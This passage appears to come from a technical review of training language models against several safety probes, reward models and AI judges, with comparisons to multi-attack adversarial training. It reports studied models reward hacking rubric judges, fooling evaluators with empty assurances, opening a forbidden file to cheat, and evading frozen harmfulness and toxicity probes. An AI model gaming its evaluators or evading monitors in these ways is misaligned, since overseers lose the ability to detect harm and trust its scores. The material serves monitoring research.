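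A frozen probe has no parameters that training can adjust. Both values of h are zero, so the predicted advantage is zero too.

In multi-task learning, training adjusts both the branch and the encoder to lower the task's loss. Updating the probes in the same way would not help, because a probe trained to lower the penalty would learn to classify everything as harmless.

The effect of extra steps found in the robot control also cannot explain round robin's lower toxicity rate, because averaging, round robin and random switching all take one step per batch. A developer who wants to use sequential updates from multi-task learning should compare them with averaging at the same number of steps, and tune the learning rate for each.

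### Different goals

A more general reason for caution is that a penalty is only a stand-in for good behaviour, whereas in multi-task learning a lower loss on new examples of a task is usually what the developer wants. A penalty can reach zero while the model remains harmful, as happened with the frozen harmfulness probes. A method that lowers all the penalties more efficiently could just reach that point sooner.

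Jeong and Yoon found it best to update similar tasks together in multi-task learning. They contrast this with domain generalization, which aims for good performance on kinds of data not seen in training. Methods for domain generalization, such as Fish, deliberately combine dissimilar tasks.

Training against several monitors is closer to domain generalization, because the developer wants the improvement to hold for monitors and prompts not used in training. Agreement among very similar probes is weak evidence that it will. This is a reason to choose penalties that differ from each other, even if they conflict more. But it does not favour round robin over averaging, since a developer can average diverse penalties just as easily as similar ones.

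## The same choice with reward models, AI judges and attack types

Reward models and AI judges resemble safety monitors more than the tasks in multi-task learning do, because their scores also stand in for something the developer cannot measure directly. Developers who use several reward models or judges must choose between averaging and switching. Researchers who train image classifiers to resist several types of attack face the same choice.

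Switching has no clear advantage over averaging in any of this work. The quality of the judges seems to matter more. Against image attacks, training on whichever attack is currently strongest often works better than either averaging or switching.

### LASeR: choosing among four reward models

In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about seven billion parameters each. In every round, Llama generated 30 responses to each prompt, and DPO treated responses as preferred or rejected based on the reward models' scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on StrategyQA (common-sense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects).

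| Use of the four reward models | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| One at random per batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| One at a time in a set order | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Ranking by agreement | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| Adaptive choice (LASeR) | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |

LASeR treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. For each batch, LASeR picks the reward model k with the highest value of

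```
c · θ_k + a · sqrt( cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c )
```

Here c is a vector that summarizes the prompts in the batch. The first term predicts how well reward model k will do on such prompts, measured by the negative of the training loss. The second is a bonus for reward models that LASeR has rarely tried on similar prompts, and a sets its size. After the update, LASeR records the negative of the actual training loss and adjusts θ_k and A_k.

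This payoff favours reward models whose rankings the language model learns easily. That may be sensible for mathematics, but it could be harmful with safety monitors. A monitor that is easy to evade would also produce a low loss, so the rule would use it more often. Worst-case use instead concentrates on the monitor that the model satisfies least. The three tests measure correct answers, not resistance to reward hacking, so they cannot show whether this problem occurs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR does not explicitly account for safety when selecting a reward model.

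The table is weak evidence about fixed and random schedules. The tests contain 556, 1,000 and 3,182 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 0.75 points. The difference between two averages probably has a similar standard error. Random and sequential choice are therefore indistinguishable, and random choice's 1.09-point lead over averaging is only about 1.5 standard errors. LASeR's 2.67-point lead over averaging is much more convincing.

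The two switching methods also took longer to converge, so they trained for 25 rounds, compared with 10 for the others. The extra rounds cancelled the main practical benefit of switching, which is the time saved by running only one reward model per response. On GSM8K, sequential choice took about three times as long as LASeR, while averaging took about twice as long.

On open-ended chat prompts, the apparent advantage of random choice disappeared. An AI judge preferred LASeR's responses to those from random choice 78% of the time, from averaging 73% and from sequential choice 71%. This compares the three methods only indirectly, but it suggests that random choice was no better than averaging.

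### Why the averaged scores did badly

Averaging may have done badly on the reasoning tests because the reward models' scores were on different scales. Each score was the log-probability that a reward model assigned to a response, and such numbers can vary much more for one model than for another. Suppose the four models score two responses as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
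|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −100 | −31 | −21 | −11 | −40.75 |
| Response B | −120 | −30 | −20 | −10 | −45 |

Three of the four models score B higher, but A has the higher average because model 1 uses a wider range of scores. Switching avoids this problem because only the order of a reward model's scores matters when it labels a whole batch by itself.

Ranking by agreement avoids it too. This method samples 100 pairs of responses per prompt and trains on the ten pairs where the reward models agree most about which response is better. It scored 1.76 points higher than averaging the raw scores. Some of the gain may come from discarding disputed pairs, since the reward models often disagreed. On MMLU questions, agreement between two of them was as low as 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

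A developer with several monitors should therefore put their scores on a common scale before comparing schedules. Otherwise, switching may look better than averaging only because the average combined scores on different scales.

### Rubric Dropout

Reward hacking is the more important test for safety. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Rubric Dropout*, using training with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria for a prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each criterion acts like a small monitor, and ordinary rubric training averages all of them at every step.

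They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Rubric Dropout changes only the reward:

1. At each step, remove a random fraction f of the prompt's criteria, but keep at least three.
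2. Score all 16 responses to the prompt on the criteria that remain, so that their rewards stay comparable.
3. Draw a new selection at the next step. Always use the full rubric for evaluation.

The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method saves no computation.

Dropout lies between averaging and random switching. Dropping no criteria gives the average, and keeping only one would be random switching. If all K criteria have equal weight and a fraction f is dropped, the standard deviation of each criterion's influence, relative to its mean, is about √(f/(1 − f)) under dropout and √(K − 1) under random switching. The medical rubrics have about 30 criteria on average. Dropping half of them gives a ratio of 1, while switching among 30 criteria would give 5.4, so dropout adds much less randomness.

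Yang and colleagues compared two judges to detect reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from separate medical and scientific benchmarks. The stronger judge did not supply the reward because it costs 20 times as much.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores for the eight-billion-parameter model first rose together. The stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern. The table shows the averages for steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

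| Criteria dropped | Medical: stronger judge | Medical: gap between judges | Science: stronger judge | Science: gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The reward on the full training rubric hardly changed.

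### How dropout might work

The proposed explanation is that dropping criteria at random makes the training signal noisier for tricks that satisfy one criterion than for broad improvements. Suppose one response gains its whole advantage over the group from a single criterion of weight 4, and another gains the same advantage from four criteria of weight 1. With half the criteria dropped at random, both advantages average 2 before GRPO rescales them, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

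The explanation would also apply to random switching, which adds more noise. But if too few criteria remain, they no longer represent the whole rubric. The medical score was slightly lower with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none. Yang and colleagues tested neither single-criterion switching nor round robin.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a trick that satisfies one usually satisfies the others. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%. In six comparisons, it improved the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. Several monitors of the same behaviour may also share a flaw, in which case switching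 between them keeps rewarding the same trick.

Most of these results come from single training runs, and scores varied considerably in the one setting that was repeated. With the four-billion-parameter model on medical questions, dropping half the criteria scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so the reported gain of 3 points disappeared in the repeat. The block-dropout gain of 2.8 points comes from the same setting and uses the lower of the two ordinary runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9. The science results are stronger, with gains of 2.1 to 7.0 points across three model sizes and two dropout rates.

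### Weak and strong judges

The choice of judge can have a larger effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a weak and a strong judge. The weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of judgments about individual criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

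They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last checkpoint that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

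The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, but the difference is large and appears in both subjects.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. About 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. A second judge may therefore help less than its separate training suggests, because it may accept many of the same bad answers.

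Even accurate judging did not make the responses better overall. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for correctness or avoiding faults.

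No schedule can correct this kind of failure, because averaging and switching only redistribute weight among the existing criteria. The same problem limits what Rubric Dropout can show, because the stronger judge in its experiments also used a rubric and could miss faults that the rubric did not cover.

### Averaging four evaluators

Using several different judges might make it harder for a model to exploit the weaknesses of any one of them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base without giving it the correct answers. They showed each solution to an evaluator model, asked "Is the answer correct?", and used the log of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

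When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with known answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model had learned new formulas that scored well with most evaluators.

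This failure is more informative than it would be with an ordinary average, because averaging logs gives extra weight to low probabilities. If three evaluators assign a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" and the fourth assigns 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logs corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. A single evaluator can therefore remove most of a response's reward, yet the model still learned to exploit the group.

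Random switching would probably not have prevented the collapse either. The training method makes the size of each update proportional to the reward minus the group's mean. At any point in training, choosing an evaluator at random therefore produces the same expected update as averaging all four, before the optimizer rescales it. A formula that fools every evaluator would earn a high reward whichever one scored the batch.

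Giving the evaluator correct answers for a small share of the training prompts worked much better than adding three extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers for 10% of the prompts and declined slightly when it had them for only 1%. The equivalent for safety training would be a small set of responses with trusted labels, mixed in with those that only the monitors have scored.

### Mean and worst-case rewards

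Research on reward-model ensembles in 2023 suggested using the lowest reward instead of the mean. Suppose four reward models each give an honest response 0.5, while a response that uses a trick gets 1.0 from the one model it fools and 0.4 from each of the others. The response with the trick has a higher mean (0.55 against 0.5) but a lower minimum (0.4 against 0.5), so training on the minimum would favour the honest response.

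Taking the minimum protects against wrongly high scores but passes on every wrongly low one. If one reward model wrongly gives a good response 0.1 and three others give it 0.9, the mean falls only to 0.7, but the minimum falls to 0.1. The minimum also requires all the reward models to use a common scale. With the raw log-probabilities in the LASeR experiment, it might have just selected the reward model that gives the lowest numbers.

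Neither rule helps when all the reward models share an error. Yang and colleagues cite a second 2023 paper on such ensembles, by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to its subtitle, the ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The four-evaluator experiment is a later example of the same limit. Taking the minimum might have worked for longer there, since the formulas fooled most of the evaluators and not necessarily all, but Rentschler and Roberts did not test it.

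### Several types of attack on image classifiers

Researchers have directly compared averaging, worst-case use and random choice in adversarial training. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. An attack usually finds one by changing the image in small, repeated steps that raise the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. Adversarial training generates such images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

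Attacks differ in how they measure the budget. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each colour value, an ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. A classifier that resists one type often fails against another. If A_k(x) is the image that attack k produces from x, the three ways to train against K attacks are:

```
AVERAGE         ( loss(A_1(x)) + ... + loss(A_K(x)) ) / K
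WORST CASE      max( loss(A_1(x)), ..., loss(A_K(x)) )
RANDOM CHOICE   loss(A_k(x)), with a new random k for each batch
```

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) attributes the first two to 2019 work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh. Madaan, Shin and Hwang introduced random choice, which they called stochastic adversarial training, in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). They conjectured that training a classifier needs to include every attack, but not all of them on the same batch. They also argued that random choice prevents overfitting to one attack.

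The practical reason for choosing one attack at random was to save computation. Generating an attack takes many passes through the network, so training with several attacks on every image took about four times as long as training with one. Switching between large AI judges also saves computation.

### Results on attacks used in training

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) collects results for all three methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each figure is the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. In the last column, an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under all three attacks.

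| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Random choice | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Worst case | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Averaging and random choice performed almost equally. Their difference of 0.3 points in the last column is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.5 if the reported spreads are standard deviations between runs. This comparison is much more precise than the one with toxicity probes, and it agrees with the first-order calculation, in which both schedules move the model in the same direction on average.

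Worst-case training scored about 4 points higher on the combined test, a difference of roughly eight standard errors. The gain came from the ℓ∞ attack, which was the hardest for every method in the table, but the classifier lost accuracy on unaltered images and on the two easier attacks. Part of the advantage comes from the choice of test, because success against all three attacks depends on the hardest one for each image, which is what worst-case training targets.

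Random choice fails if it leaves out an attack that turns out to matter. The variant E-AT switches only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because a classifier that resists both usually resists ℓ2 too. It scored 42.4 on the combined test with the standard budgets. When Jiang and Singh tripled the ℓ2 budget, E-AT scored 25.5, compared with 35.6 for worst-case training on all three attacks.

They also took a network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks and trained it on ℓ1 attacks alone. After one pass through the data, it had lost much of its resistance to ℓ∞ attacks. Round robin with blocks that long could cause the same kind of forgetting.

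### When one attack dominates

Worst-case training does not always give the best results. *Cooperation or Competition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with averaging on three datasets. The paper also tested MSD, a worst-case method that can combine attack types because it compares them at every step of the search for an adversarial image. The table shows the percentage of images on which the classifier withstood all three attack types.

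| Dataset | Average | Worst case | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55.4 | 21.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 21.0 |

Ordinary worst-case training did much worse than averaging on MNIST and somewhat worse on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues blame "player domination", in which one attack always has the highest loss and the others never influence the update. They prove that in certain linear models, this can stop worst-case training from converging, while averaging still reduces the total loss.

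An example with a single feature shows how the training can cycle without settling. Suppose the feature has an average value of +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and an attack can shift it by 1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack moves the averages to −0.5 and +0.5. A negative weight then works best on the attacked images. The attack reverses direction in response, which makes a positive weight best again, and the weight keeps changing sign.

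Their remedy adjusts the attacks' budgets for each batch in proportion to their gradients, enlarging the budget of the attack with the largest gradient and shrinking that of the attack with the smallest. The classifier then trains most on the attack it performs worst against, which should make that attack less dominant later. This raised the worst-case result from 21.2 to 61.3 on MNIST and from 37.6 to 42.9 on CIFAR-10.

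A developer who trains on the highest of several monitor penalties can check for the same problem by recording which monitor gives the highest penalty on each batch.

### Results on unseen attacks

Training on the strongest attack, or worst-case training, may also help against attacks not used in training. Jiang and Singh tested a larger CIFAR-10 network on six other kinds of image change, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. With worst-case training, the network classified 24.4% of images correctly under all six changes, compared with 21.9% for the random choice between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and 19.1% for training on ℓ∞ alone. RAMP reached 26.1%. Average accuracy over the six changes was almost the same for worst-case training (49.6%) and random choice (49.4%), so worst-case training did better on all six together because its errors fell on the same images more often.

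The closest results for averaging come from Ibrahim and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their averaged classifier withstood a set of unseen attacks on 16.9% of images, compared with 27.4% for MSD. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers were trained on different attacks. A classifier trained on an ℓ∞ attack alone did best of the three, at 28.9%, so training on more attack types does not guarantee better protection against new ones.

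Their own method, REx, adds a penalty for unequal losses to the average:

```
average loss over the attacks + β · variance of the losses between attacks
```

This pushes training towards the harder attacks without ignoring the easier ones. It raised the averaged classifier's score on the unseen attacks from 16.9% to 27.9%. Against an attack that changes an image's colours, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 63.5%. A developer could apply the same formula to monitor penalties, although equal penalties could also mean that the model evades every monitor equally well.

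The ranking of methods again depended on the setting. On MNIST, a simple network trained by averaging over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks withstood those attacks on 55.5% of images, compared with 19.3% for one trained with MSD. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their choice of network explains MSD's poor result.

### How RAMP uses gradient projection

RAMP combines two ideas, one for the conflict between attack types and one for the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Gradient projection serves the second purpose. In each pass through the data, RAMP trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on attacked images. It then compares the two resulting changes, g_clean and g_adv, in each layer:

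```
p = max( 0, cos(g_clean, g_adv) ) · g_clean
change to the layer = 0.5 · p + 0.5 · g_adv
```

RAMP keeps much of the ordinary change if the two changes point in similar directions. If they conflict, it discards the ordinary change for that whole layer, whereas PCGrad removes only the conflicting part. In a test with ℓ∞ attacks alone, projection raised accuracy under attack from 47.4% to 48.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 84.5%. The gains are small, but the extra training on unaltered images takes only 6 seconds per pass, compared with 78 seconds for the adversarial training.

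RAMP handles the conflict between attack types by picking the two that are hardest to resist together, usually ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and training on the worse of the two for each image. When the network classifies an image correctly under one attack, a penalty also pulls its predictions under the other attack towards those correct predictions. The combined result of 44.6 is only slightly above the 44.0 of plain worst-case training, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors.

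In safety training, RAMP's projection would reconcile the main loss with the penalties, the likelier source of conflict in the toxicity experiment.

### Why attacks differ from fixed monitors

Adversarial training recomputes every adversarial image from the classifier's current parameters, so a change to the classifier that works against earlier images may not work against new ones. But a model that has learned to evade a frozen probe can keep evading it the same way.

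The training signal differs too. An adversarial image still has a known correct label, so a low loss means that the classifier has labelled it correctly, whereas a low monitor score doesn't guarantee that the output is free of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Even adaptive attacks can give misleading results. Ibrahim and colleagues describe defences that distort a classifier's gradients, so attacks that follow the gradient fail, but attacks that don't use gradients can still break the classifier. Researchers therefore test classifiers with a broader set of attacks than they use in training.

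Probes that are updated during training most resemble these attacks, so the comparison of averaging, random choice and worst-case training is most likely to apply to them. With frozen probes, worst-case training would still target the probe with the highest score, but the model could lower that score by evading each probe in turn.

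## Whether monitors left out of training still work

A developer who trains against some monitors can hold others back to check the result. If the monitors are similar, this check becomes less independent as the number of training monitors grows, and switching between the training monitors instead of averaging them does not help. Experiments on safety probes have not compared how these schedules affect held-out monitors. They do show that it matters whether gradients pass through the probes and whether the developer refits the probes as the model changes.

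### How closely a held-out probe follows the training probes

For example, a developer might have eleven linear probes for toxicity and hold one out of training. Their weight vectors all have length 1, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.25, the average that Wehner and Fritz found for their probes. If training uses only one of the other ten and shifts activations backwards along its weight vector, the held-out probe's score falls by 0.25 for every 1 that the training probe's score falls.

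If training uses the other ten together, the shortest shift that lowers their scores equally runs along the mean of their weight vectors. A shift of length 1 in this direction lowers each training score by 0.57 and the held-out score by 0.44. The held-out score therefore falls 0.44/0.57, or 0.77 times as much as the training scores. For K training probes with pairwise cosine c, the ratio is

```
K · c / ( 1 + (K − 1) · c )
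```

At c = 0.25, this gives 0.40 for two training probes, 0.63 for five and 0.91 for thirty.

The schedule hardly affects the ratio. Averaging pushes along the mean of the probes' weight vectors at every step. Round robin and random switching push along one weight vector at a time, but their combined push is in the same direction once all the probes have been used about equally. Very long blocks could be an exception. If the main loss undoes the effect of earlier blocks, most of the remaining shift comes from the latest probe, and the held-out score is only weakly related to that probe's score.

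The held-out score, like the training scores, can fall because the model has become less toxic or only because its activations have shifted. Suppose the training scores fall by 4. If the model's behaviour has changed, the held-out score should also fall by about 4. If only the activations have shifted, it falls by 1 after training with one probe and by 3.1 after training with ten. The two causes are easy to tell apart with one training probe but much harder with ten, so the held-out probe is a less independent check after training with ten.

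The same calculation gives a reason to use more probes. With one probe, training can lower the penalty by exploiting that probe's estimation errors, which are unrelated to toxicity. With ten, it has to move activations along the direction that all the probes share. That direction is more likely to carry information the model uses when it writes something toxic, so moving along it is more likely to change what the model writes. The held-out score alone cannot show whether the model's behaviour has changed, so a developer has to measure that separately.

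### Why AUC can miss the damage

Lowering every score by the same amount or halving every score doesn't change the AUC, but either can stop an alarm with a fixed threshold from working.

For example, suppose toxic and harmless texts have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.96, and a threshold halfway between the means catches 89% of toxic texts. The table shows what happens if training lowers every training score by 2.5 standard deviations and the held-out scores fall in the proportions above.

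| Probe | AUC | Toxic texts caught at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any probe, before training | 0.96 | 89% |
| Training probe, afterwards | 0.96 | 11% |
| Held-out probe, one training probe | 0.96 | 73% |
| Held-out probe, ten training probes | 0.96 | 25% |

A developer can repair this kind of damage by choosing a new threshold on freshly labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz believe fine-tuning did something similar to their own probes, lowering the scores but mostly preserving their order. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports such a shift in experiments with frozen harmfulness probes. The average scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones were on the safe side of the threshold, but the two groups were still easy to separate.

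However, the shift is not always uniform. When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiments, the AUC of the probe fitted before training fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. In a longer run of 400 updates it reached 0.30, which means that the probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones, and no new threshold can fix that. A newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so the model had not lost the information.

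### AUCs in the toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz tested their toxicity-trained models with the training probes, two held-out probes fitted beforehand on separate data, and two retrained probes. They tested models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the penalty was a probe's score, and with DPO, where the probes only labelled pairs of responses.

| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
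|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes in round robin | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, average of ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In SFT, every AUC stayed above 0.94, and held-out probes worked no better after training with ten probes than with one. The small drops in AUC fit the calculation. Compared with SFT without a penalty, training with one probe lowered the training probe's AUC by 0.032 and the held-out probes' by 0.010. With ten probes, the drops were 0.016 and 0.014, so they were closer in size. But drops in AUC are not the same as score shifts, and these differences may be noise. If the AUCs come from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, a standard formula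 gives each one a standard error of about 0.03.

In DPO, using ten probes seems to have helped. The held-out AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.938 for one probe, which Wehner and Fritz describe as a 90% reduction in error. But the noise could be even larger here, because these models gave few toxic responses. With about 14 toxic responses among 100, an AUC of 0.938 has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the difference between the two AUCs.

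More surprisingly, DPO with a text classifier damaged the probes most, although it used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe labels gives the model an incentive to preserve the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This is hard to reconcile with the training method, because the model trains only on text in both versions. The probes and the classifier were used only before training, to label responses from the original model.

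The retrained probes' low AUC of 0.770 is also odd, because probes fitted to the trained model's own activations should work at least as well as older ones, yet the held-out probes reached 0.866. A shortage of toxic examples could explain the gap. Only 11% of this model's responses were toxic, so a new sample of 500 would contain about 55.

None of these results shows which schedule is better for monitoring. The ten-probe DPO run averaged the probes and the ten-probe SFT run used round robin, but the runs also differed in their main loss, their training data and whether gradients passed through the probes. Any of these differences could account for the higher AUCs in DPO.

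### Gradients through the probe

Fel and colleagues provide better evidence about gradients because they varied them within one training method. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on number puzzles, with the target number stored in a file that the model was not allowed to open. Ordinary training soon led the model to open the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated this cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the score.

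The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and prohibited actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradients, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 without them. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the drop may come from a uniform shift in the probe's scores.

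That cannot explain the harmfulness results, which use AUC. When training used gradients through the original probe, the probe's AUC fell to about 0.6. When the same probe supplied a reward without gradients, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, close to the 0.87 of a model trained without any penalty for harmfulness. Fel and colleagues also took a training objective that sent no gradients through the model's own probe scores and added a penalty that did, which lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 on another. Each harmfulness setting was run only once.

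Gradients are therefore a likely reason why SFT and DPO affected the toxicity probes differently, and this explanation does not involve the schedule. But it is incomplete, because SFT with gradients damaged the toxicity probes much less than it did the harmfulness probes.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether refitting the probes during training makes them harder to evade. The probes were the only source of safety training. Each round had three steps:

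1. The model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probes scored every token of these responses. A training step then lowered the scores, while a second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.
3. The probes stayed as they were (the frozen regime), continued fitting from their current weights (updated), or started again from scratch (retrained).

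When there were several probes, the loss included the sum of their penalties at every step, which is equivalent to averaging the penalties and using a larger penalty weight. The experiments did not include round robin or random switching.

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The models evaded the frozen probes, but updated probes made them much less harmful. Retrained probes did about as well as updated ones.

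The number of probes mattered less. On Mistral, using 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 updated nonlinear probes gave nearly the same balance between low harmfulness and general ability, and using 64 did only slightly better. Nonlinear probes apply a small learned transformation to the activations before the linear step. A single linear probe, which lacks this transformation, gave a comparable balance. Extra probes may still help in some cases. On Llama, 16 nonlinear probes reduced harmfulness more than one linear probe at the same level of general ability.

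The toxicity probes all had the same task, but the probes in these sets could specialize in different kinds of harm. The fitting procedure assigned each harmful token to one probe, which had to flag it, and required that no probe flag harmless tokens.

Several probes also worked better than one in the honesty experiments. These used Qwen3-14B and MASK, a benchmark that asks a model for its belief and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with several nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with several linear probes.

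With 100 test prompts, each of these rates has a standard error of about 0.05. If the results are independent, the gains over the original model are 2.3 to 4.2 standard errors, while the gap between 0.63 and 0.75 is less than two standard errors. All three gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because each comes from the checkpoint that scored highest for honesty on this same benchmark, among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability.

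### Detection after refitting

The same study fitted new linear probes after training to test whether the concepts were still detectable. The table gives the probes' AUC for harmfulness at the best layer.

| Training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
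| Updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The changes are small in all three regimes. On new examples from the dataset used to fit the probes, the AUC for dishonesty was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards. On MASK, where the study measured the gain in honesty, the AUC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

All these AUCs come from retrained probes, so they do not show that a monitor kept from before training would still work. Fel and colleagues come closer to testing this by leaving a copy of the original probe unchanged while training against a version that they refitted after every update. At the checkpoints they selected, the unchanged copy had an AUC of 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama, so refitting the training probe did not prevent the copy from degrading.

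A developer who updates the probes used in training will probably have to refit the held-out ones too. After refitting, the held-out probes' independence comes only from their labelled data. If the training and held-out probes use the same labelled examples, refitting could make the two sets nearly identical.

Refitting also takes compute. In the harmfulness experiments, each refit required the current model's activations on 1,500 labelled responses, while the training step itself used 32. Any number of probes at the same layer can share those activations, so adding probes takes little extra compute, but refitting them frequently takes a lot. With round robin, the developer would also have to refit the probes waiting their turn, or they would be out of date when training used them.

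### Whether refitting matters most

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* concludes that refitting the probes at all matters more than whether the refit starts from scratch. The gap between frozen and refitted probes supports this only for training that sends gradients through the probes.

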